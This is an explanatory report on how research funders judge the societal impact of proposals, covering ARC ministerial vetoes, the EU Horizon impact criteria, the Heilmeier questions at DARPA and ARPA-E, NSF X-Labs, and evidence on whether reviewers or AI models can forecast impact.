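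This brought the statement into peer review, where NSF's Broader Impacts criterion had always been. The university's certificate is a weak check on exaggeration, since the university gets the money if the project is funded. The ARC also publishes the statements for the rounds it has announced, so Australians can read what benefits researchers promised, though the statements don't show whether those benefits arrived.

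### When ministers overruled the experts

Four ministers rejected projects that the ARC had recommended after peer review. *Trusting Australia's Ability* (Sheil, Dodds and Hutchinson, 2023), a government-commissioned review of the ARC, gives most of the dates and reasons.

| Minister | Years | Projects rejected | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendan Nelson | 2004–2005 | 10 | Poor value for money |
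| Simon Birmingham | 2017–2018 | 11 | Poor value for money |
| Dan Tehan | 2020 | 5 | National security |
| Stuart Robert | 2021 | 6 | Poor value for money |

Sheil and colleagues count eight vetoes by Birmingham, but reports from the time give 11. The higher number also fits the count by the deans of Australia's arts and humanities faculties, who reported 32 vetoes in total in DASSH's *End to ministerial vetoes at ARC* (2024). They said that most of the vetoed projects were in the humanities.

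Ministers therefore vetoed roughly one project for every 900 that the ARC funded. An applicant was far more likely to be rejected at peer review, where about four in five failed. The risk of a veto was higher in the humanities, though, and applicants could do little to reduce it. According to Universities Australia's *Australian research grants announced* (2018), three of the researchers Birmingham had turned down won funding in the next round, under Tehan. They may have improved their proposals, but the result also suggests that it mattered who was minister.

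Robert's six vetoes are the clearest evidence on whether a better impact statement satisfies politicians. The ARC announced them on Christmas Eve 2021, three years after the National Interest Test began. The chief executive had to be satisfied with an applicant's statement before the minister saw the project, so the six projects Robert rejected had already passed the test. Some members of the ARC's College of Experts, the academics who help assess applications, resigned in protest. Campus Morning Mail reported that others wrote a letter asking that the minister stop using the test to overrule peer review.

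A few vetoes may also discourage people from applying. A historian who hears that a minister has rejected a colleague's project may choose a safer topic or a less provocative title, and no count of vetoes would include her. Sheil and colleagues describe despair among researchers and harm to Australia's reputation abroad, but they relied on submissions and interviews and did not compare what scholars proposed before and after the vetoes.

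A separate council funds Australian medical research. Its research committee considers grants before it advises the minister, and Sheil and colleagues knew of no case in which a health minister had vetoed one. This procedure may have helped prevent vetoes, but health ministers probably also had less reason to intervene, because voters can more easily see the point of cancer research than of medieval poetry.

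### The 2024 law and what ministers can still do

Sheil and colleagues recommended that a new ARC board approve individual grants, with the minister able to intervene only over national security. All three reviewers had held ARC grants, and Sheil had once run the agency, so their trust in peer review is unsurprising. The government agreed, at least in principle, to all ten of their recommendations. Parliament passed the law in March 2024, and it took effect that July. The conservative Coalition, whose ministers had used the veto, voted against it.

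Ministers still approve the funding guidelines and can block a grant over security, defence or international relations, according to *Govt research vetoes stamped out*. They can also approve grants in designated programmes, such as large research centres.

It may be hard to check whether ministers use the security power properly. In 2020 the ARC referred 18 recommended projects to the security agencies, and Tehan rejected five of them. The reviewers found that the grounds were not always clear, which led some people to suspect political interference. The reviewers wanted any future minister who used the power to explain the decision to Parliament, or to a parliamentary intelligence committee if the reasons were secret.

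The National Interest Test outlasted the general veto, and the Australian Research Council (2025) still required it in guidelines published in August 2025. In its 2026 report, the ARC promised to reconsider the test as part of a wider effort to cut paperwork. It will also consider asking people outside universities to advise on societal impact and national interest, which academic assessors may be poorly placed to judge.

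Under the same plan, the ARC will replace its 15 funding schemes with seven from 2027. One of them, called Prioritise, will pay for about three projects a round on subjects of national importance, at A$4 million to A$6 million a year each. The education minister will approve these grants. This power is easier to defend than a veto over an individual historian's project, because the minister will choose among a few large projects that address announced government priorities. That is closer to choosing between fields, a choice for which Weinberg wanted public criteria.

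### An impact assessment that ran only once

Australia also tried judging impact after the research was done. The ARC held its Engagement and Impact Assessment in 2018, using case studies much as the REF does. Assessors rated universities on their work with people outside academia, the benefits of their research and their support for producing such benefits. Unlike REF results, the ratings did not determine funding.

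The ARC never held a second round. Sheil and colleagues recommended ending the assessment along with Excellence in Research for Australia, an older exercise that rated research quality. They argued the assessment allowed too little time between the research and its use. They also doubted the rigour of the case studies, which they thought might reward good style, especially if money ever depended on them.

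One of the reviewers' own examples shows the problem with timing. Martin Green's group in Sydney invented a type of solar cell in 1983, and by 2021 it accounted for 91% of the world's production of silicon solar modules. An assessment with a window of ten or fifteen years could easily miss the original discovery. But the reviewers chose this example as one of 14 success stories in their report, so they evidently found case studies persuasive for some purposes.

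Universities mostly complained about the effort. In 55% of the 154 submissions that addressed the two exercises, respondents said the exercises had outlived their usefulness. The University of Sydney described them as a way for universities to talk largely to themselves. It said taking part in the quality exercise used more than 40,000 hours of staff time. Nobody gave a comparable figure for the impact assessment, so it may have drawn criticism because of its association with a more burdensome exercise.

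We can't tell whether the assessment made Australian research more useful, because there was only one round and no comparison group. Britain kept its version despite similar complaints, but British universities had large sums at stake. In Australia, the ratings affected reputations, and Sheil and colleagues thought universities had come to care more about international rankings, which help attract fee-paying students from abroad.

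The reviewers suggested that the ARC instead evaluate the results of its own grants over a period long enough to see their full effects. The evaluation could include the failures that universities leave out of case studies.

### A third of the marks in Europe

The EU funds research through seven-year programmes. Horizon 2020, which ran from 2014 to 2020, had a budget of about €77 billion, a third of it for "Societal Challenges" such as health, clean energy and food security. *Who benefits from ex-ante societal impact evaluation in the European funding arena?* (de Jong and Muhonen, 2018) explains how the European Commission chose among the teams that applied.

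Reviewers gave each proposal up to five points each for excellence, impact and implementation (the management of the project). A proposal needed at least ten points in total to be eligible. A team with full marks for its science and management but only three points for impact would finish with 13 points, below a rival that scored 4.5 on everything for a total of 13.5. At NSF, a panel that treated Broader Impacts as pass or fail would probably have preferred the first team.

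A difference of two points in the score could easily determine whether a proposal was funded. About half the proposals to the Societal Challenges in 2014 and 2015 missed the threshold, and the Commission funded only 10.7% of those that met it. It also multiplied the impact score by 1.5 when ranking proposals for innovation projects, which are closer to the market.

Even so, impact may have had more or less than a third of the influence on which proposals won. If reviewers gave nearly every strong proposal 4.5 points for impact, the other two scores decided the winners. If they disagreed more about impact than about science, impact could have mattered more than its official weight. To find out, researchers would need the scores of winning and losing proposals. de Jong and Muhonen called for studies that compare impact sections with reviewers' reports and countries' success rates. They found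 that earlier evaluations had mostly considered the effects of whole EU programmes. Such evaluations can't show whether proposals with high impact scores went on to do more good.

### Outcomes chosen in advance

The Commission tells applicants which benefits it wants before they apply. Under Horizon 2020, the impact section had to address five points:

- the expected impacts listed in the call
- better capacity for innovation and use of new knowledge
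- stronger companies
- other important benefits to society or the environment
- effective plans to spread and use the results

Horizon Europe, the programme for 2021 to 2027, kept the three criteria but asks applicants to describe a pathway from results to outcomes to impacts. Results are what the project itself produces, outcomes are the medium-term changes that follow when people use those results, and impacts are the wider effects on society, the economy or science. The Commission's work programmes, which announce its calls, list each topic's expected outcomes and the wider impacts to which they should contribute.

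For example, the Commission might specify in a call on hospital infections that hospitals should detect resistant bacteria sooner, as part of a wider aim of reducing deaths from infection. A team that proposed a faster test as its result would have to explain which hospitals would adopt the test, what might stop them, and how earlier detection would save lives. This requirement is closer to a theory of impact than NSF's criterion is, because the applicant has to connect each step to the next.

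It also makes it easier for reviewers to compare proposals. NSF panels may have to compare summer jobs for students with a possible new antibiotic, whereas reviewers of this call would compare different ways of detecting bacteria. But they would still have to forecast whether hospitals would buy the test. Applicants could also repeat the call's wording, and a team that foresaw a different and perhaps greater benefit would have to fit it into the Commission's plan.

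### Who can write a good impact section?

de Jong and Muhonen suspected that the impact criterion favoured researchers from countries with stronger research systems. They analysed 60 accounts of how research in the social sciences and humanities had affected society. Of these, 44 came from countries that the Commission classed as high-performing in science and technology, such as Belgium and the Netherlands, and 16 from low-performing ones, such as Croatia and Portugal.

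| People outside academia who were involved | High-performing countries | Low-performing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 17 of 44 | 3 of 16 |
| Citizens | 31 of 44 | 8 of 16 |
| Governments and politicians | 26 of 44 | 13 of 16 |

The EU's list of impacts mentioned companies but not governments. A Croatian sociologist who advised a ministry could describe that work under "other" benefits, but she might reasonably conclude that the Commission valued a Belgian colleague's work with a transport company more.

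Researchers from the high-performing countries also tended to report their impact in more detail. A Belgian account listed about 50 teaching tools, the three centres that trained teachers to use them and a book for a wider audience. A Croatian account said only that a report had gone to "all relevant ministries, media and to general public". Some researchers in high-performing countries said they pursued impact because their national funders required it, a motive nobody in the other group mentioned. National requirements may therefore have given them practice that helped them compete for European funding.

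This concern is plausible, but it does not prove unfair treatment. De Jong and Muhonen did not examine any proposals or scores. Members of a research network chose and wrote up the cases, and seven of the 16 from low-performing countries came from Croatia. With so few cases, the differences in contact with companies and governments could be due to chance. Some of the disadvantage may also reflect a real difference, since a team with no contact with users is less likely to have its results used.

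Consultants who specialise in EU proposals could widen the gap. An inexperienced team can hire one to turn a vague promise into a detailed pathway to impact, but only if its university can pay. Reviewers might then reward the consultant's knowledge of the form. De Jong and Muhonen recommended better briefings for applicants and funding to help the weaker countries get better at producing impact, which would go beyond helping them describe it.

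### Why the European Research Council is a poor comparison

The European Research Council (ERC) seems to offer a test of the impact criterion, because it is part of the same EU programmes but judges proposals on scientific excellence alone. Critics might conclude that the criterion was useless if ERC projects produced more benefits than the collaborative ones, while defenders of the criterion might claim success if ERC projects produced fewer.

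Neither conclusion would follow, because ERC grants mostly go to individual scientists who choose their own topics. The collaborative programmes pay teams from several countries to work on topics set by the Commission. The ERC's projects therefore include much more basic research. A new hospital guideline is much more likely to come from a project about hospitals, whatever criteria reviewers used to select the project. Some ERC projects may also take decades to find a use.

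The Commission could isolate the effect of the impact criterion within a single call. Reviewers would score proposals as usual, and the Commission would rank them once with the impact score and once without it. It could then fund some projects that won only with the score and some that won only without it, and evaluators could follow both groups. The topics, team sizes and rules would be the same, so a lasting difference in benefits would be evidence about the impact score.

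The next EU programme may tie impact more closely to industry. In July 2025 the Commission proposed about €175 billion for research from 2028 to 2034. The proposal would keep the ERC and link much of the collaborative work to a new European Competitiveness Fund. Member states and the European Parliament must agree on the final rules. If the fund's industrial priorities determine the expected outcomes, applicants will benefit more from contacts with companies, and social scientists whose research is used mainly by ministries could find it harder to compete.

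## Do the Heilmeier questions work better in mission-driven agencies?

Nobody has shown that the Heilmeier questions work better than an ordinary impact statement. Agencies that follow the DARPA model also set goals before researchers apply and let their staff choose, change and stop projects. Studies of ARPA-E, an American energy agency based on that model, show that its staff often used those powers, but not whether the research did more good as a result.

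### What the questions ask

The engineer George Heilmeier ran DARPA, which funds ambitious research for the US military, from 1975 to 1977. A few years earlier, the Mansfield Amendment had tried to limit Pentagon research to projects with a direct military use. The exact wording of Heilmeier's questions is uncertain. Murray Wiki's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists seven that he was "purported to have asked", while DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* has eight, with separate questions about cost and time.

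Suppose the chemist who studies how plastic breaks down in seawater now wants to invent a fishing line that won't last for decades if a boat loses it. The table gives DARPA's eight questions, slightly shortened, and the answers she might write.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do? (No jargon.) | Make a fishing line that stays strong for a year and then breaks down in the sea |
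| How is it done today, and what are the limits of current practice? | Most crews use nylon, which lasts too long. The degradable lines she has tested weaken too soon |
| What is new, and why should it succeed? | A slowly dissolving coating delays the breakdown. It has worked on short samples for two months |
| Who cares? If you are successful, what difference will it make? | Lost line would trap fewer fish and turtles, if crews bought it. They would pay at most 20% more than for nylon |
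| What are the risks? | The line may not break down in cold water, and the coating may be toxic |
| How much will it cost? | $2 million |
| How long will it take? | Three years |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams" to check for success? | At 18 months, the line keeps 80% of its strength after six months in a seawater tank. At three years, five boats have used it for a season without extra breakages, and old line breaks down ten times faster than nylon |

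In an NSF proposal, she could promise to train two students and give a talk at an aquarium, and a reviewer could judge the chemistry without considering either. In her Heilmeier answers, the benefit depends on the line's strength and price, so a reviewer who doubts that crews would pay 20% more has found a weakness in the project itself. She also has to say what could go wrong. But her answers still include a forecast, because she could pass both exams and then find that nobody buys the line.

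NSF also asks applicants how they will assess success, but it has seldom acted on the answers. At an agency like DARPA, a team that fails an exam can lose its funding.

### Choosing the goal first

DARPA uses the questions to assess proposed research programmes, which are groups of projects with a common goal. Before researchers apply, a DARPA manager therefore has to explain who cares about the goal.

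ARPA-E works similarly. In 2010 it announced a programme for electric-car batteries that would cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour of storage, when typical lithium-ion systems cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants had to explain how they would reach that price, but they didn't have to come up with a reason why cheap batteries would matter.

The agency's programme directors are technical experts who serve renewable three-year terms. Each one designs a programme, asks for short concept papers and invites full proposals from the better applicants. Outside experts review the proposals, but the programme director recommends the winners to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees. Each winning team then negotiates dated technical milestones and reports on them every quarter. By law, programme directors must recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations (National Academies, *An Assessment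 of ARPA-E*, 2017).

An agency with these powers relies less on forecasts than a funder that judges impact only from a proposal. Suppose it funds ten projects at $1 million a year for three years, and after one year four of them clearly won't work. Stopping those four frees $8 million, enough to try eight other ideas for a year. A conventional funder that chose the same ten projects would usually fund all ten for the full three years.

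### Managers often overruled the reviewers

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses ARPA-E's internal files to study how programme directors chose among proposals from 2009 to 2015. Reviewers had scored most proposals from one to five on their impact on the agency's mission, their scientific merit, the team and the management plan. If ARPA-E had simply funded the proposals with the highest scores, it would have rejected about half of the projects it funded.

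Programme directors tended to choose proposals that divided the reviewers, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. The projects they funded despite low scores did as well on average as the other funded projects, judged by short-term results such as publications and patents.

This suggests that overruling the reviewers did no obvious harm, but it is weaker evidence that doing so helped. Goldstein and Kearney compared funded projects with one another, and nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have achieved. If reviewers' scores contained little information, a lottery might also have produced equal results. Kearney invests for a firm that supports some companies funded by ARPA-E, as the paper discloses.

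### What happened to struggling projects

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used an earlier analysis by Goldstein and Kearney to examine what programme directors did after making an award. The average award was $2.3 million. Every quarter, the programme director rated each project green if on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed critical milestones and might not recover. Of these ratings, 55% were green, 38% yellow and 7% red.

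At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The true share was probably higher, because the database did not record cases where a programme director changed a milestone's target or date without replacing the milestone. The average project gained half a year and $200,000.

ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early (about 6%), and 22 of those finished on a red rating. At ATP, an older federal programme that supported industrial research, 77 of 768 awards (10%) ended early between 1990 and September 2004. About 11 of those 77 (14%) ended because of a lack of technical progress, while more than half ended for business reasons, such as a change in a company's strategy or owner. ARPA-E therefore seems to have been more willing to stop projects that were failing technically, although its overall termination rate was lower.

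Ending projects at their first red rating would sometimes have been a mistake. About a third of red ratings improved by the next quarter, and some projects recovered after several red quarters in a row. But the programme directors who rated the projects could also change the milestones, so a better rating might mean either that the team had solved its problem or that the director had lowered the target.

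*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E programme staff responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that had their budget or timeline cut were less likely to produce short-term research results than others of a similar final size. Staff may have correctly identified the weaker projects, but a cut can also disrupt a team's work. To separate these explanations, ARPA-E would have to randomly choose some struggling projects to leave alone. The National Academies noted that there was no control group and that creating one would be extremely difficult.

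### From patents to useful products

Patents and publications don't show whether anyone benefited. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* describes a 2020 study that compared 25 start-ups funded by ARPA-E with 1,262 others. After their awards, the ARPA-E companies obtained patents at twice the rate of the others, adjusting for other factors, but they had limited commercial success. ARPA-E had chosen these companies for their promise, so some of the difference in patents may have existed without its help. Energy technology also takes a long time to reach the market, and a battery invented during a three-year project may not go on sale for another decade.

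In a second review, the National Academies (2026) concluded that ARPA-E reduced the risk of adopting new technologies and made private investment more likely, and that Congress should keep funding it reliably. These conclusions are about the whole agency and don't show how much any one of its practices contributed.

Admirers of DARPA often point to the internet, which grew out of a computer network the agency funded. People choose such examples for their success, so the examples can't show DARPA's average return. REF case studies can't show Britain's average return for the same reason.

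### New agencies and X-Labs

Other American agencies have adopted parts of the model. ARPA-H, which funds health research, gave its officials a form based on the Heilmeier questions, in DARPA's wording (ARPA-H, 2024). This shows that the questions have spread, but it doesn't show whether they improved anyone's decisions.

NSF has borrowed more from how DARPA organizes research than from the Heilmeier questions. In May 2026, NSF announced $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent research teams working on technologies that universities and companies can't easily develop. NSF chooses the topics, including quantum devices and AI for physical systems, much as it will for the directed funding that Stone described in September.

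NSF asks for many of the same things as the Heilmeier questions, though its call for proposals doesn't mention Heilmeier. In eight pages, a team must describe its mission, compare its idea with current technology, and set out the results it wants within five to seven years and the technical benchmarks it must reach. NSF doesn't ask a separate question about risks. It gives roughly equal weight to the team and the mission, and its selection criteria don't mention Intellectual Merit or Broader Impacts. The awards are special contracts rather than grants.

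NSF plans to pay for the work in stages:

| Stage | Length | Most a team can receive | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | 9–12 months | $1.5 million | Plan the lab, its budget and its milestones |
| Phase 1 | 24–36 months | $50 million a year | Carry out the research and meet enough milestones to compete for more money |
| Phase 2 | Varies | Not fixed in advance | Develop the technology further or turn it into a new venture |

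NSF decides at the end of each stage which teams may continue. During Phase 1, it pays more for technical progress than for regular reports. Each progress milestone must have a measurable test, and NSF pays only after it accepts the result. It expects even good teams to miss some of their riskier targets, and a team can qualify for Phase 2 without meeting them all.

Teams propose their own milestones, so they have a reason to suggest tests they can easily pass. NSF can refuse, but its staff would need to know the technology well enough to recognise an easy test. It is too early to say how well they recognise and refuse such tests. NSF says it will hold an introductory webinar in January 2027 on its newest topic.

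### A test that nobody seems to have run

No agency appears to have tested the Heilmeier questions separately from the institution around them. X-Labs won't provide a test, because NSF changed the size of the awards, the type of contract, the kind of team and the application all at once. Goldstein and Kearney note that research on DARPA has mostly been qualitative, and their own work on ARPA-E is about managers' decisions rather than the questions applicants answered.

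A test would be fairly simple to design. An agency could randomly assign half the applicants in a competition to answer the Heilmeier questions and the other half to write an ordinary impact statement, then manage all the winning projects in the same way and compare the results. A foundation that makes conventional grants could run the same trial to find out whether the questions help when nobody can stop a project. Either funder would need many projects and several years to compare results, but could learn sooner whether reviewers agreed more about one kind of application than the other.

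### Research without a final exam

The Heilmeier questions suit research when someone can describe success in advance. A chemist can say how strong a fishing line should be, but a mathematician who wants to understand a pattern in the prime numbers can't say what she will have discovered after 18 months. She could promise three papers, but she could write them without making any progress on the problem. Two former DARPA programme managers, John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt, have argued against creating an ARPA for every purpose. According to Good Science Project's *It's a DARPA-filled Week*, they accept that the ARPA approach is goal-oriented but say it is "not a panacea" for the problems of American innovation.

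Milestones can do harm even when the goal is clear. The National Academies warned that early-stage projects could suffer if they had to attract investors before anyone knew whether the technology worked. They also cited Manso's (2011) theory that strict rules for ending failed projects can work well for small improvements to existing technology, but that exploring new ideas requires patience and tolerance for early failure.

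ARPA-E's willingness to renegotiate milestones fits that theory better than a fixed rule would. When a team misses a target, its programme director tries to find out what the team learned and whether the target was realistic, and the director may set harder targets for a team that meets its own easily. This requires technically skilled staff with time to follow each project, and a funder would not gain such staff by adding eight questions to its application form.

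## Can reviewers predict impact before the research is done?

Reviewers agree only weakly about proposals. Among strong proposals, their scores predict later scientific influence only slightly better than chance. Nobody seems to have tested whether their scores for societal impact predict benefits to society.

Reviewers can agree about a project's impact and still be wrong, and a reviewer who correctly predicts its scientific influence may not predict its benefit to patients. For example, two reviewers might agree that a cheap new malaria test will save many lives, but hundreds of scientists could cite the research without any clinic ever using the test.

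### How often do reviewers agree?

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores for 2,267 applications to two British research councils, one for social science and one for engineering and physical sciences. Pairs of reviewers had an average correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Members of the funding panels agreed more, at 0.38, but they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before scoring. Both figures are for judgments of whole proposals, not just their impact.

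The Dutch Research Council asks for a separate score on how useful the research could be to society and the economy. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) uses one of the council's competitions to study how much reviewers agree and how much the proposal text matters. The competition offered grants of €800,000 to early-career researchers in the social sciences and humanities. The council sent each of 182 applications to two regular panellists, whose scores counted, and two extra panellists, whose scores did not. A random half of the extra panellists received the full proposals, and the others saw only the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary.

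If the full text contained information that panellists recognised as important, the extra panellists who read it should have agreed more with the regular panellists. The table shows how often an extra panellist and a regular one ranked the same application higher out of two. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| What panellists scored | Extra panellist read the full proposal | Extra panellist saw only the CV and summary |
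|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 58.9% | 55.2% |
| Quality of the researcher | 59.7% | 62.0% |
| Quality of the proposed research | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Usefulness to society and the economy | 52.6% | 53.0% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Panellists who had read the full text still agreed about usefulness barely more often than expected by chance.

That limits how accurate their forecasts could have been. If two panellists each identified the more useful of two projects 70% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree 58% of the time. Agreement of 52.6% corresponds to each being right about 61% of the time, or less if they shared biases. This estimate is rough because Simsek and colleagues broke ties at random, which pulls agreement towards 50%, and because with 367 comparisons the true rate of agreement could easily be several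 points higher.

The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect of the text on the overall ranking. It also covered only the first round of a competition for individual researchers, where a CV may matter more than it would for a large team. Panellists may also have got most of what they needed from the one-paragraph summary. *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* reports that some features of applicants' writing were associated with higher scores but explained only a moderate part of the variation. Even so, a funder that asks for two pages on impact should not assume that those pages would change its panel's choices.

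### What reviewers favour, and who else might help

Science Foundation Ireland, a public funder of science and engineering, asked reviewers for written comments on impact. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *How to evaluate ex ante impact?*, found that the reviewers favoured short-term, tangible benefits, especially commercial ones. They wrote in more detail about what applicants planned to do than about what might result. They also often discussed scientific impact in the section meant for economic and societal impact.

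In *Think of Impact Statements As Maps, Not Short Stories*, Ma (2020) reports that some reviewers said they could not judge long-term impact because it depended on what the research found. Such a reviewer may reasonably favour a sensor that a company could sell in two years over a study that might change cancer treatment in twenty. If most reviewers do this, they will agree with each other more often without becoming better at predicting which project does more good.

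Ma recommends that reviewers judge a project's likely products only in programmes with specific, short-term goals. For exploratory research, they would instead assess the applicant's plans and existing partnerships, much as they were meant to under the official Pathways to Impact rules.

Funders can also add reviewers who know how others use research. Science Foundation Ireland did this in 2014 and 2015, when its separate impact panels included people from industry and government. In 2016, panels made up only of academics reviewed both the science and the impact. *Does the Inclusion of Non-academic Reviewers Make any Difference* (Luo, Ma and Shankar, 2021) compared 164 review reports from the three years. The mixed panels wrote longer reviews, covered a broader range of impacts and discussed them more concretely.

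In *What role should non-academics have in evaluating the potential impact* (Luo, 2021), one academic reviewer welcomed help from non-academics. Asked about turning laboratory findings into treatments, the reviewer admitted, "I write [about] it but I do not really have any clue". Other academics worried that industrial reviewers would be too cautious about surprising ideas or would threaten funding for basic research.

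The comparison can't show that outsiders caused the difference, because the mixed panels also differed in having only impact to discuss. Most of the outsiders came from Ireland, while all the academics came from abroad, so local knowledge may explain why the mixed panels said more about Irish beneficiaries. More detailed comments are also not necessarily more accurate. *Panel composition as pathway to impact*, a study of research on gender issues, found that panels with stakeholders rated projects relevant to those stakeholders more highly. The stakeholders may have recognised useful work that academics would have missed, or they may have argued for their own cause.

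### Do scores predict scientific influence?

The largest test used 137,215 research grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH panels judged each proposal's scientific and technical merit, and the proposal received a percentile rank, with 0 the best. After controlling for applicants' earlier publications, grants, experience and institutions, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) found that projects ranked about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents. The panels therefore seem to have learned something from the applications that they could not have learned from a CV.

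*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall) examined the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants ranked 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, the ranks explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. The rank would put a highly cited project ahead of a less cited one about 54% of the time. Of 1,987 projects with a perfect rank of 0, 17% produced no citations.

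Both findings can be true. Suppose projects ranked 5 average 300 citations and projects ranked 15 average 255, but individual projects in both groups range from none to several thousand. An official choosing between two proposals by rank would often pick the one that ends up with fewer citations, but would still gain many citations by following the ranks across thousands of grants.

Fang and colleagues' result matters more to a funder deciding which of its good proposals to reject. They suggested that reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals, and a lottery or the agency's priorities could then decide among them. But grants ranked 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, which is a reason for some caution about this approach.

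Neither analysis could show what rejected projects would have achieved. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) used a statistical correction for this problem. It covered 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals, funded and rejected, that the Novo Nordisk Foundation received between 2012 and 2018. It measured online attention outside academia as well as publications and citations.

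Overall, the scores were at best weak predictors of any of these outcomes. Scores from reviewers whose own papers were close to the proposal's topic were the exception and predicted all of the outcomes. But even these reviewers made large errors about the proposals they liked best, overestimating many of them. Their negative opinions were more accurate. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence on funding decisions but were no better at predicting results.

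If a forecast's usefulness depends on close knowledge of the subject, a funder may need different experts to forecast scientific and societal impact. Franzoni and colleagues did not test this. Online attention is also a poor measure of benefit, since a paper can attract it by being wrong.

### Is research aimed at a disease more useful?

Patents give slightly more direct evidence of practical use. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) followed 365,380 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8% led directly to a patent, but 31% produced papers that private-sector patents later cited. For 5% of grants, the citing patent was on a drug that had reached the market.

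Favouring projects that name a disease would have helped reviewers only slightly. Private-sector patents cited the results of 35% of disease-oriented grants and 30% of the others. Grants for research involving patients did almost exactly as well as the rest. Among patents on marketed drugs alone, grants that were not aimed at a disease did about as well as those that were, though they may have taken longer to be cited.

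The real difference may be larger than these figures suggest. Software classified a grant as disease-oriented if its abstract matched a disease term, and even a biologist who only wants to know how cells divide has good reason to mention cancer there. The comparison covers only medical research, so it can't show whether pure mathematics would do as well. A patent may also cite a paper to satisfy a legal requirement, or may protect a product that fails.

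Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers' scores predict societal benefit, as Li and Agha did for citations. The Dutch Research Council could start, because it already records a separate usefulness score. It would have to follow both highly and poorly rated projects and look for people who had used the results.

### Can AI forecast better than reviewers?

Some funders already use AI to sort applications. La Caixa, a Spanish foundation, uses it to find proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people then check its suggestions.

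Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on the British applications. The best had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between reviewers. It matched panellists much less closely. The models saw only part of each application, and confidentiality rules limited the team to small and medium-sized models that could run inside a secure system, so stronger models might do better. Sandström and Thelwall, in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), ran a similar test on Swedish medical fellowship proposals from 1994. The highest correlation with expert scores was 0.33, from a model that had read only titles and summaries.

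These tests measure how well AI imitates reviewers, so a model with a perfect score would still forecast poorly if the reviewers do.

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead compared forecasts with what happened. It used questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and scored six AI models only on advances that appeared after their training data ended. When asked whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. The models were far better at picking which of four methods would succeed. GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

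The yes-or-no questions were harder in one way than a funder's choice, because many of the false statements were slightly altered versions of real findings. A model could foresee roughly what would happen and still get a detail wrong. OpenAI and its rivals have also released stronger models since. The result is a reason not to assume that a model that understands the science can tell which projects will work, but it does not show that current models can't.

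Other tests are further from the decision a funder faces. *SciImpact* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two papers, datasets or other research products had more citations, patent references, media attention or downloads. A small model trained on such comparisons outperformed some much larger ones. But the models judged finished work, and many of the papers were old enough for a model to have learned about their success during training.

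### Why a useful forecast is usually wrong

Large benefits are rare, so even good reviewers will mostly favour projects that do not produce them. Suppose 1,000 researchers apply to a funder, 5% of their projects would have a large impact, and reviewers correctly classify 70% of those projects and 70% of the rest. The reviewers would favour 320 projects, of which 35 would have a large impact.

| | Would have a large impact | Would not | Total |
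|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers favour | 35 | 285 | 320 |
| Reviewers do not favour | 15 | 665 | 680 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 320 favoured projects, or 11%, would have a large impact, but the reviewers' judgments would still help the funder. If it can pay for 100 projects, choosing at random from the favoured group would give it about 11 large successes, compared with five if it chose at random from all the applicants.

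If writing and reading an impact statement costs $2,000 per application, the funder and applicants together spend $2 million to gain six extra successes. That is worthwhile if each success is worth more than about $340,000, as a new treatment surely would be.

If reviewers were right only 55% of the time, 6% of the favoured projects would succeed. That accuracy may be closer to what Fang and colleagues found for citations among strong proposals. The funder would gain one extra success, which would have to be worth nearly $2 million to justify the cost. It would gain nothing if the impact judgement only repeated the science score, and exaggerated statements could lower reviewers' accuracy further.

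The reviewers also turn down 15 of the 50 projects that would have had a large impact. The funder has money for only 100 projects and would reject most of these 50 either way, but it would reject fewer by using the forecasts. Choosing from the favoured group would leave out 39, compared with 45 if it chose at random.

A real forecast of fast-growing research topics had a similar record. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, cites a study by Khanbayov and Kurban in which 27% of the topics their method picked met the standard for success, compared with 13.5% of all topics. The method did twice as well as chance, even though almost three-quarters of its picks fell short of the standard.

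Gracia, whose company has its own method for detecting such topics, also shows that the wrong comparison can easily make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Of all the medical topics he tracked, 1.4% grew fast enough to count as successes, compared with 22% of those on his method's list of candidates. Choosing at random from that list would therefore produce a far higher success rate than medical research as a whole. Similarly, a funder that compares its grant winners with the average scientist may credit its reviewers with differences that already existed between applicants and other scientists.

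### Rewarding promises or rewarding results

Ex post assessment avoids the need to forecast but makes different mistakes.

| | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors judge | What applicants say will happen | What the evidence says did happen |
| Who does better than they deserve | Researchers who promise too much | Researchers with good luck, older projects or thorough records |
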